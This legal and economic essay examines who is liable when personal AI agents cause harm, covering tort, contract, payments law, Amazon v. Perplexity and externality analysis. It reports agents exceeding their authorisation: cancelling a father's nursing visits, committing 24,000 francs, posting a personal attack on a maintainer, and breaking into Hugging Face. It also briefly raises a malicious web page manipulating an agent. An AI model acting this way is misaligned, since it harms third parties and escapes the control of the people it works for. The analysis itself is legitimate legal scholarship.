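The best-known attempt at such a defence came from Air Canada. Its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites this case and reports no examples of the defence succeeding. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls her bill banning the defence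 "a simple but powerful guardrail", though "powerful" seems too strong given that the defence hadn't worked.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows that evidence. In California, the daughter couldn't defend herself by arguing that the agent had cancelled the visits on its own, but she could argue that no reasonable user would have expected it to, or that the developer was more to blame. A jury might find it hard to tell the permitted arguments from the forbidden one.

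The law could have a clearer effect when a jury divides fault by percentage. It lets defendants present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and software is probably neither. If so, the daughter couldn't ask the jury to assign half the blame to the agent, which can't pay.

AB 316 doesn't mention disclaimers or make users liable for everything their agents do. According to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim.

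### Yao's framework for dividing responsibility

Yao proposes a more detailed way to decide whether the user or the developer is responsible. The main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's messages and actions, and any approvals. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans, in which partners know what they are trying to do, fit their parts to each other's, and adjust as they go. An AI agent can appear to do the same without sharing the plan, so Yao looks for the point at which it departed from what the user had authorised.

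A court would examine the particular step that caused harm and ask four questions about the log:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affected a third party?

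The daughter's objective was to cancel subscriptions she no longer used. The agent mistook the nursing visits for a subscription and cancelled them, so the step was connected to her objective although she hadn't authorised it. She had given the agent access to her email, and it acted without confirmation. Yao would apply the control test from contractor law. Because the daughter chose the goal and the agent chose the method, responsibility would shift towards the developer who let it cancel services without asking.

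The result would differ if the agent had abandoned her objective, for example by writing to her father's friends about his health instead of cancelling subscriptions. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic". An employer remains liable when a delivery driver detours to buy lunch, but usually not when the driver takes the van to the beach for a weekend. If an agent goes on a frolic, Yao would free the user from vicarious liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

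When a person controls software step by step, as with a calculator or text editor, Yao would apply the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings.

Much of this depends on an accurate log, which a defendant may be the one keeping. Yao suggests that courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against whoever controlled them. The company would usually control the records of a hosted agent, but with OpenClaw it could be the user, who could delete the most damaging messages from her own computer.

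#### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. A "Reasonable Agent" would require confirmation before high-risk acts, show how certain it was and where its information came from, check during long tasks that it was still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A court can check for these features without judging the quality of a neural network. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

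Yao thinks a user's share of fault may increase if she switches the confirmations off through an "informed, specific, and risk-proportional waiver." Suppose the father's losses are $50,000 and a jury would normally put 70% of the blame on the developer and 30% on the daughter. If she had switched off confirmations after a clear explanation, the jury might reverse those figures, raising her share from $15,000 to $35,000. Her father would still be entitled to $50,000 in total.

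The waiver has limits even between the developer and the user. A user who lets an agent send replies automatically hasn't given it permission to invent accusations. Yao would still call the design defective unless the software gave detailed warnings, restricted the agent's permissions, or asked the user again before the agent made such accusations. OpenClaw's setup question wouldn't be enough, since Yao observes that a single permissions prompt at setup does little once an agent has begun acting over time.

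#### The user who supervised least

If courts relied on the control test alone, users would have a legal reason to supervise their agents less. Reading drafts and correcting the agent's methods gives a user more control, which makes her look more like an employer. She would look more like a contractor's client if she typed one sentence and left the agent to work unsupervised.

The law on human contractors limits this problem in several ways. A client who carelessly hires an obviously unfit contractor can be liable, and for some especially dangerous work the client stays responsible even after giving it to somebody else. The contractor is also a person or company the victim can sue. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, but the developer may be an unpaid hobbyist. Given the limits of product liability, someone an agent falsely accused might be unable to recover damages from either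 the user or the developer.

Yao reduces the difficulty by also considering how much autonomy the user knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs, which are ordinary negligence questions. Courts could use the control test only to decide whether a user who was not at fault should still pay, and decide separately whether the user was careless to delegate so much.

### Two versions of the Shambaugh case

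The user's liability for the agent MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh could depend heavily on what the user knew. Suppose that the agent's post contained a false and damaging statement of fact (Shambaugh himself doubts it did) and that he could identify the user. He would still have to prove under American defamation law that the user was at fault. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person generally has to show at least negligence. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a court might treat a well-known maintainer as a public figure in a dispute about his project.

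If the user saw nothing before or after publication, a claim that required knowledge or recklessness would probably fail. Shambaugh would have a better chance if he only had to prove negligence. The user had told the agent to blog and to answer maintainers without asking first, so disagreements with named people were almost certain. OpenClaw's general warning would add little to this evidence.

Yao divides the same case into stages. The user authorised the agent to contribute code and blog about it. When the agent turned a rejected contribution into a personal attack, it moved towards a frolic. When it published the attack without review, the developer's design became relevant too. This would be a sensible way to divide responsibility if the software had a company behind it, but in Shambaugh's case the user's instruction not to ask still looks like the most important fact.

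If the user saw the post soon after it appeared, left it online and kept the agent running, *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952) is a good comparison. Somebody had written a defamatory message about a woman on the wall of the men's toilet in a bar. Her husband asked the bartender to remove it, but it was still there later that evening. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the bar's owners liable for leaving it up. MJ Rathbun's user presumably could have taken the post down too.

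Seeing the post wouldn't prove that the user knew it was false, but the user had good reason to check once Shambaugh had answered it publicly. The frolic argument would also be weaker, because an employer who learns that the van is at the beach and lets the driver keep it can't easily call the rest of the trip unauthorised. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, protects people from liability for information that somebody else provides online, but if the agent is merely the user's tool, it's hard to argue that somebody else provided the post.

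The user's account falls between these versions. They denied reading the post before publication but learned of the angry reactions afterwards. Shambaugh's best claim might therefore concern the days when the attack stayed online, although much of the damage may already have happened.

### When reasonable care isn't enough

Under negligence law, an injured person recovers nothing if everyone was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Suppose the daughter had separated her father's emails, turned on approvals and checked the sent folder every evening, but a hidden fault still led the agent to cancel the visits. She would owe her father nothing in negligence, even though she had benefited from the agent's convenience and he had borne part of its risk.

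One alternative is the rule that whoever carries out an ultrahazardous activity pays for the harm it causes. The rule covers activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply it to advanced AI because advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He was writing after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

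The rule is a better fit for a laboratory testing a model capable of hacking than for someone using an agent to manage a private inbox. American courts normally reserve it for uncommon activities with a serious risk of physical harm. Personal agents are becoming common and mostly cause other kinds of harm. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue for different rules in different settings, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and legislation. That seems more promising than one rule for all AI. A company with millions of customers can spread the cost of unavoidable mistakes among them, but the daughter can't.

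In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) would extend strict criminal liability to users for risks that are common knowledge, and create separate offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Prosecutors might then cite setup warnings as evidence that everybody knew the risk. Strict liability could deter reckless users, but it might also punish someone who had taken every sensible precaution, and making that person pay compensation is easier to justify than giving them a criminal record.

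### Anonymous users

None of these rules helps a victim who can't find the user. Shambaugh expected that search to take at least two subpoenas. Krook points out that the intentions of anonymous users are unknown. In Shambaugh's case, the user probably has the records that could show what they saw.

Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) summarises an article in which Boddy and colleagues, a group of Harvard researchers, propose treating agents somewhat like dogs. Each agent would have a "digital collar" with information about its capabilities and the person responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable owner would have to become a kind of corporation, with assets or insurance, before it could use the open network.

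In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes the medieval English categories behind a closely related Harvard framework. Low-risk systems with clear owners are like Pomeranians, and dangerous systems with owners are like pit bulls. Open-source models that thousands of people copy and modify are more like foxes, which nobody owns, and dangerous systems beyond anyone's control are like wolves. MJ Rathbun doesn't quite fit any of these categories because its owner was hiding.

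A collar would help only if platforms checked it. GitHub could require one before an agent submitted code, but a user could still pretend the agent was human or register it under a false name. Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who uses an agent to publish evidence of her employer's wrongdoing. GitHub could keep the user's name private and release it only under a court order. Shambaugh would then need one subpoena instead of several, if the name was real.

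## Contracts, payments and platform accounts the agent uses

Some third parties already have an agreement with the agent's user, so they don't have to track down an anonymous user or prove that anyone was careless. A shop has an order, a bank has an account agreement, and GitHub has the terms the user accepted when opening an account. These agreements can cover purely financial losses, which tort law mostly excludes. Businesses with such agreements can usually ignore the agent's disclaimer.

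### When an agent's promise binds its user

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step, which describes a personal AI agent well. Under section 14, a contract can form between a program and a person, or between two programs, even if nobody looked at the terms. Section 9 attributes a message to a person if sending it was that person's act. The official comment says this includes acts by the person's electronic agent, which it calls a tool.

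The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. Under the Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's act is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Whether the act is attributable to that person depends on other law.

Under both statutes, ordinary contract law still determines whether an agent's message is a binding promise, and it generally goes by how a reasonable recipient would understand the words. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced a man's agreement to sell his farm, although he insisted that he had written it on a restaurant bill as a joke. Courts have treated computers in much the same way. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake.

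Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through more doubtful reasoning. It argues that an OpenClaw agent's emails and transactions bind the user because the user sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent, as a client does with a human representative. But software can't be a legal agent, and an email isn't binding unless it contains a promise that the recipient could reasonably take seriously.

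#### Protection for errors

UETA's main protection for mistakes, section 10(2), lets an individual cancel the effect of an error made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, return anything received, and not have benefited from it. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that never shows an order summary.

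Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, apply section 10(2) to a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They think the customer could reverse the purchase if the agent gave no way to catch the mistake. They add that a provider's disclaimer wouldn't remove this right, because the parties can't contract out of the section.

This reading is right about disclaimers but overstates whom the section protects. When a user's own agent orders 100 mugs, the user hasn't made an error in dealing with the shop's software. The argument is a little stronger if a company hosts the agent and the user mistypes an instruction to it. Even then, the shop could fairly object to losing the sale because another company left out a review screen.

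The section may help outsiders more. Suppose a plumber negotiates by text with a homeowner's agent and mistakenly types $120 for a $1,200 job. The agent accepts within a second, without asking him to confirm the price. Because he made the mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent, he can probably withdraw if he reports the mistake promptly and hasn't taken the money.

The general law of mistake governs most other errors. Stern and Greenwood explain that a party can undo a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, materially harmed that party, and wasn't a risk that party bore. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether a provider's disclaimer is enough to put the risk on the customer.

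Section 154 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* suggests a partial answer. A person bears a risk that "agreement of the parties" allocates to them, which here means the user's agreement with the shop, not the user's promise to the agent's developer. But a person also bears the risk if they knew that their knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. The shop could argue that the setup warning shows the user did so, and the user's acceptance could then again help a third party.

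Some users will be sellers. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent that sells a product for half its value, and mention a real company head who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted. That is probably the sensible choice when the discount is small, whatever a court would have decided.

### The Davos commitment

Sebastian Heyneman's agent promised 24,000 Swiss francs that he didn't have. Whether the promise bound him depends mainly on how the messages looked to the businessman who received them. Companies pay to sponsor events in Davos, so an offer of this size from a startup founder wouldn't have seemed absurd. The businessman couldn't see Heyneman's instructions, and a secret limit on what a representative may promise normally doesn't bind someone who couldn't have known about it.

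Heyneman could argue that the exchange was only preliminary, since sponsorships usually come with a signed contract. He could also search the messages for something that should have made the businessman doubt the promise of 24,000 francs, such as an earlier statement by the agent that Heyneman had no budget. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay. His position would have been much worse if he had said nothing the next morning and turned up wearing a sponsor's badge, because people can adopt a deal by accepting its benefits. Without the messages nobody can be sure who would have won, but if they read like an ordinary acceptance, the businessman had the better case.

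If American law applied and the contract was binding, the organisers could claim the profit they had expected, minus any loss they avoided. For instance, if they resold the sponsorship for 18,000 francs, Heyneman would owe about 6,000.

A court might well apply the Swiss Code of Obligations, which lets people escape a contract if they mistakenly promised significantly more than they intended. That fits Heyneman's case well, if the court treats the agent's error as his. But people whose own carelessness caused the error must compensate the other side for losses from the failed contract, unless the other side knew or should have known about the error. If the organisers had spent 1,500 francs on printing his company's logo, he might owe them that amount and escape the rest. This seems fairer than making the organisers absorb the cost or making Heyneman pay for the whole sponsorship.

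#### The United Nations' model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines to whom an automated system's act is attributed. If they haven't agreed on one, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. The user can't avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

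Article 8 then provides an exception that UETA lacks. The other party can't rely on the agent's act if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Heyneman would have to satisfy both conditions. He might meet the first by showing that he had asked only for a speaking slot. A user who had accepted a clear warning that the agent might spend money would find that condition harder to meet.

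The second condition is a bigger obstacle, because an agent that passes for its user weakens the user's defence. A businessman who thinks he is texting the founder himself has little reason to suspect that the founder would be surprised by the promise. If the agent had identified itself as software, a large and abrupt promise might have looked suspicious.

This gets harder when both sides use agents, because neither human may have known about the transaction when it happened. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at roughly 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code, found that he did not know the other side would be mistaken, and let the trades stand. That test works for a program with fixed rules but is less useful for a personal agent, whose user never wrote any rules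 about sponsorships.

### A mistaken order for $600

Suppose a user asks her agent to buy one $60 desk lamp, and it uses her debit card to buy ten for $600 from a small online shop. The shop charges the advertised price and delivers all ten. The user then asks her bank for a refund.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. For example, a consumer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. But Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. Software isn't a person, so the bank can treat an AI agent's order as the user's own. If the agent orders ten lamps and the user receives them, the bank can also argue that she benefited from the transfer.

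If a company hosts the agent, arguing that the company is the other person probably wouldn't help the user, because the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has given the card or login details. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable when, for example, a relative or colleague exceeds the permission they were given. That closely resembles an agent buying ten lamps when the user asked for one.

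The exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. A user whose agent has started overspending should therefore contact the bank as well as disconnect the agent.

Under guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief tricks a consumer into revealing login details and then uses them to make it. A user would have a good argument for a refund if a malicious web page got her agent to reveal her card number and a thief spent $600 with it. Her argument would be weaker if the page got the agent itself to send the $600, because the bank could reply that she had authorised the agent that made the payment.

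Credit card law leads to a similar result for the lamps. It generally limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but that limit doesn't apply to use by someone with apparent authority. A shop that receives the right card number, name and delivery address has good reason to think the order is genuine.

An agent's disclaimer can't take these protections away, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates agreements in which consumers waive their rights under it. The user loses her claim over the lamps because she gave the agent access to her money, and she would lose it even if she had never accepted a warning.

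#### How a card dispute reaches the shop

The shop can still end up paying, because the card networks have their own dispute rules. Suppose the user tells her bank that she didn't authorise the order, without mentioning the agent. The bank credits her account and uses a chargeback to reclaim $600 from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback with the order record and proof of delivery. For online orders, the shop usually bears the loss from fraud unless the cardholder's bank confirmed her identity during the purchase, for example with a one-time code.

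In the table, the shop paid $400 for the lamps and $20 for delivery, and its bank charges $15 for a lost dispute. The table leaves out return postage and ordinary card fees.

| What happens next | User | User's bank | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps the lamps and gets no refund | Pays $600 for ten lamps | No loss | Makes $180 |
| The shop takes the lamps back and refunds the user | No loss | No loss | Loses $20 |
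| The user disputes the payment, keeps the lamps, and the shop loses | Gets $600 back | No loss | Loses $435 |
| The bank refunds the user with its own money | Gets $600 back | Loses $600 | Makes $180 |

The shop does worst in the third row, even though it did nothing wrong. A user who honestly reported that her agent had ordered too many lamps would probably get no refund from the bank, so she has a reason not to mention the agent, and the shop may be unable to prove that one was involved. A voluntary return costs far less than a dispute, so shops will often do better to accept one even when they don't have to.

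If an agent sends $600 to the wrong person through a payment app, there is no sale for a card network to reverse, so the user must find that stranger and ask for the money back. The recipient generally has to return money sent by mistake, but may have a defence if they spent it innocently.

#### What the card networks have added

In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both programmes issue substitute card numbers, called tokens, that the networks can tie to a particular agent and restrict. In October 2025 Visa added its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which an agent signs its requests so that a shop can check whether Visa has approved the agent.

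These measures can prevent some mistakes. With a $100 limit on the token, the payment for ten lamps would fail and nobody would lose anything. The measures also produce better evidence, though it doesn't always help the user. If the user had set a limit of $1,000, the record would show that the agent stayed within it, and the shop could use that against a claim of fraud.

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs a statement of what the agent may buy and on what conditions, which can go beyond a spending limit. If the user authorized one lamp and the agent bought several, the signed statement would prove that the agent had exceeded its instructions. It wouldn't by itself establish who should pay, and in their 2025 announcements Visa and Mastercard didn't promise users a refund when an approved agent bought the wrong thing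 by mistake. Unless a network, bank or agent provider chooses to cover such errors, the user bears the loss under the older rules, or the shop does if it loses a dispute.

### Account terms

Users accept a platform's rules when they open an account. Amazon's conditions make customers responsible for all activity under their account or password. GitHub permits "machine accounts" for automated work, but a human must accept the terms for the account and is responsible for what it does. Under those terms, the person behind the agent MJ Rathbun would probably struggle to avoid responsibility by arguing that it had acted alone.

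The user's promise to GitHub helps GitHub more than it helps Scott Shambaugh. GitHub can suspend the account or remove a post, but the promise doesn't normally give Shambaugh a right to compensation. He can still complain to GitHub, which is much quicker than suing someone whose name he doesn't know.

Sometimes the agent clicks "I agree". Melcher, Culp and Harned, in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, warn developers that if the click doesn't bind the user, the platform may remove the agent and try to hold the developer liable. UETA suggests that the click can bind the user, since a contract can form without anyone reading the terms. A court may still hesitate to hold the user to those terms if the user never asked the agent to open an account. Melcher and colleagues recommend that agents pause and show the terms to the user, or at least keep a record of what they accepted. Pausing seems better,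 because a user who only gets a record may find out afterwards that the agent accepted terms they would have refused.

A user's consent also doesn't settle whether the developer is liable to the platform. Melcher and colleagues list breach of contract, trespass, copyright, unfair competition and computer hacking among the claims a developer could face for unauthorised access. The main American test of the hacking claim is a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

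### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it wouldn't allow this. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Perplexity had reportedly agreed to an earlier request to stop and then resumed with Comet. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and demanded that its agents identify themselves, which would also have let Amazon block them.

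Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and its Californian counterpart. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that the complaint also described the undisclosed shopping as a violation of Amazon's terms. According to SiliconANGLE, those terms prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". A customer could argue that buying a lamp isn't data gathering, though the Assistant's screenshots weaken that argument.

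Perplexity called Amazon's suit an attempt to suppress a competitor whose product undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Both sides may have partly commercial motives. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest lamp skips sponsored listings, and Amazon has launched its own shopping agents.

#### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she banned Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. She accepted that the agents had the users' permission but found strong evidence that they lacked Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company that combined people's social media contacts kept triggering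 messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and then vacated it on 4 August. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The hacking law applies to a person who gains entry to a computer, but the Assistant is a tool, and Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. On those facts, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

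The court also considered that, under Amazon's theory, a customer who asked Perplexity to buy something might be guilty of helping it break into Amazon's computers. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had complained, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers who chose the Assistant might not blame Amazon for that.

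Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the decision as giving AI developers some protection. The protection is narrow because the court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or whether greater control over an agent would count as access. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

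That footnote matters to users because if they are the ones entering Amazon's store, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a lamp, since it would struggle to prove a loss worth the legal fees. But it could close the customer's account, which would hurt someone who relies on it far more than it would hurt Perplexity.

#### Amazon's return to court

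On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter if Amazon proves it, because the August decision depended on the evidence about how those servers worked.

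So far, a user's permission has probably protected Perplexity from one hacking claim, on one set of facts, but it hasn't given the Assistant a right to use Amazon's store. To win a contract claim, Amazon would still need to show that Perplexity was bound by Amazon's terms, perhaps because the company had accepted them itself. Amazon could also bring a tort claim that Perplexity persuaded customers to break their own agreements.

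Amazon has acted against a second agent without waiting for a court. In September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions the customers had accepted. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Constantin quotes Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

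The comparison is reasonable where an agent creates work for the business, as when staff must sort out its mistaken orders. It is less persuasive where the agent does only what the customer could do by hand and the business mainly loses a chance to show adverts. In both cases, Amazon's engineers can enforce its preference by detecting and blocking the agent, whereas Matplotlib's volunteers could enforce theirs only after an agent had submitted code.

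## The economics of harm that falls on others

Amazon can block unwanted agents from its store, but most people who receive an agent's messages can't block the agent. Their safety depends partly on choices the user makes for her own reasons, such as whether to keep a confirmation step switched on. Economists have a well-developed theory of how a user can sensibly accept a risk for herself while exposing other people to far too much of it.

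### A confirmation step that costs $50 a year

Suppose an agent's confirmation step takes its user about two and a half hours a year, and she values that time at $50 in total. The step cuts the yearly chance of a seriously harmful act from 2% to 0.5%. Such an act would cost her $500 and third parties $10,000. These figures are hypothetical, because nobody has reliable accident rates for personal agents.

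Some risk remains because confirmation steps can fail. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs, despite a safeguard that should have made it ask first.

The step lowers the chance of harm by 1.5 percentage points, so it saves the user an average of $7.50 a year (1.5% of $500). That isn't worth $50 to her, so she switches it off. If the agent could harm only her, this would be the right decision. But the step also saves third parties an average of $150 a year, so the total saving is $157.50 and the step should stay on.

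Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, judges precautions by whether they minimise x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of the precaution, p(x) is the chance of an accident with that precaution in place, and h is the harm. Separating the user's own loss, u, from the third parties' loss, h, gives:

total cost = x + p(x) × (u + h)

| Average yearly cost | Step on | Step off |
|---|---|---|
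| User's time | $50 | $0 |
| User's losses | $2.50 | $10 |
| Third parties' losses | $50 | $200 |
| Total | $102.50 | $210 |

A user who never has to pay for other people's losses ignores the third row. She compares $52.50 with $10 and switches the step off, although this raises the total cost by $107.50.

The third parties' losses are an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who choose it. In the classic account, *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou argued that business owners care about the private return on their investments and not the social return, so when the two differ, self-interest leads them to invest in ways that aren't best for society. The usual remedy is to make the person who chooses the activity pay its full cost, through a tax or liability.

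#### Why accepting one's own risk is different

Disclaimers can be efficient when the user bears the $500 loss. Shavell shows that if customers understand a product's risks, they treat the losses they expect to bear as part of its price. A company that skimps on worthwhile safety then loses customers, even if the law never makes it compensate them. Some users would reasonably choose a cheaper agent that interrupts them less and carry the risk themselves.

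This depends on users knowing the risk. In Shavell's example, customers who don't know that electric pencil sharpeners can throw off splinters place no value on a warranty against splinters. Manufacturers therefore disclaim liability for the injuries and have too little reason to prevent them. Similarly, if an agent's mistake would cost its user $5,000, the confirmation step would save her $75 a year and be worth having. If she thought mistakes were a tenth as likely as they are, she would value the step at $7.50 and switch it off.

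A better warning could correct her mistake about her own losses, but it wouldn't solve the problem for third parties. A setup screen showing the exact probabilities would only confirm that she saves $42.50 a year by switching the step off.

Her conscience might lead her to keep the step on, which is worthwhile if she counts other people's losses at a little over a quarter of her own. Many users probably care that much about their friends and customers, whose goodwill they also need, but fewer will care that much about a stranger such as Scott Shambaugh.

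### Why third parties can't bargain for protection

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase objected to the way economists had followed Pigou. Stopping a factory's smoke helps the neighbours but harms the factory, so Coase thought the question was which harm to avoid. He also argued that the people involved would often settle this themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

Suppose the only third party at risk is the user's business partner. Keeping the step on would save him $150 a year and cost the user a net $42.50. If he pays her $60 a year to keep it on, he gains $90 and she gains $17.50. If the law instead makes her pay for his losses, she keeps it on without any payment from him. The step stays on either way, and the law affects only which of them pays for it.

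This kind of bargaining fails when the third parties are 300 people in an address book. Each would save an average of 50 cents a year, which isn't worth the trouble of negotiating, and each could hope that the others would pay. Bargaining is even harder for strangers. Shambaugh couldn't have paid the user of the agent MJ Rathbun to supervise it, because he didn't know he was at risk. There is also something objectionable about paying people not to endanger others, since anyone could then make money by threatening to switch off a safety feature.

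Bargaining is more realistic between companies. Amazon and Perplexity know who they are dealing with and could agree on terms for shopping agents. Coase knew that bargaining is often costly, and his argument is a reason to pay more attention to legal rules when the people affected can't negotiate.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Shavell credits the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi with the first analytical work on how liability rules affect behaviour. Calabresi suggested looking for the person who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. If the user could prevent a $10,000 loss for $10 and the victim could prevent it for $20, the user should spend the $10 and the victim should do nothing.

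Who can most easily prevent a personal agent's mistake depends on the mistake. A developer can write code once that limits how many messages every user's agent sends in an hour. A user is more likely to know that a weekly email comes from her father's nurses. A supplier who gets a strange order can call to check it.

Shavell warns that looking for a single cheapest avoider can mislead, because in most accidents both sides should take precautions. Suppose the user keeps the confirmation step on, and the supplier can cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.2% by calling about unusual orders. If the calls cost $5 a year and save $30, they are well worth making. But a supplier certain of full compensation would have no reason to make them. Courts can deal with this by reducing the damages of victims who were careless themselves.

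That defence should depend on what the victim could have done to prevent the harm. A supplier can check an order, but the target of a false blog post usually has no easy way to stop it.

#### Care and activity

Shavell also distinguishes how carefully people do something (care) from how much of it they do (activity). Keeping the confirmation step on is a form of care. Activity includes how many jobs the user gives the agent and whether she runs an agent at all.

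Negligence law can encourage care. If courts treat switching the step off as careless, a user who can pay damages will keep it on. She then owes nothing when the agent still makes a mistake, so she has no reason to consider the $50 a year in losses that others still bear. Suppose she values the agent's help at $80 a year. Her time and her own expected losses cost her $52.50, so she is $27.50 ahead and keeps using it. Including the losses to others, the total cost is $102.50, which is more than the help is worth to her, so on these figures she should stop.

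Under strict liability, she would pay for the remaining losses, so she would stop. Strict liability would also encourage precautions that a court can't observe, such as reading each request properly before tapping "yes". Shavell concludes that strict liability is generally most useful when an activity stays dangerous despite reasonable care, as blasting does. An agent that makes payments all night without supervision might meet that condition, but one that drafts emails for its user to send probably doesn't.

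### When the user can't pay

Liability changes the user's decision only if she has assets to lose. Lawyers call a person who can't pay what a court orders "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such people take too little care and engage too much in risky activities, because they can't lose more than they own, however much they owe.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, expresses this by replacing h with min(y, h), meaning whichever is smaller, the person's assets or the harm. With the user's own loss included, her cost under strict liability becomes:

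user's cost = x + p(x) × (u + min(y, h))

If she can pay the full $10,000, the step saves her $157.50 a year and she keeps it on. If she can pay at most $2,000, it saves her 1.5% of $2,500, or $37.50. That is less than $50, so she switches it off again. Under strict liability, she would keep it on only if she could pay at least about $2,833 in damages.

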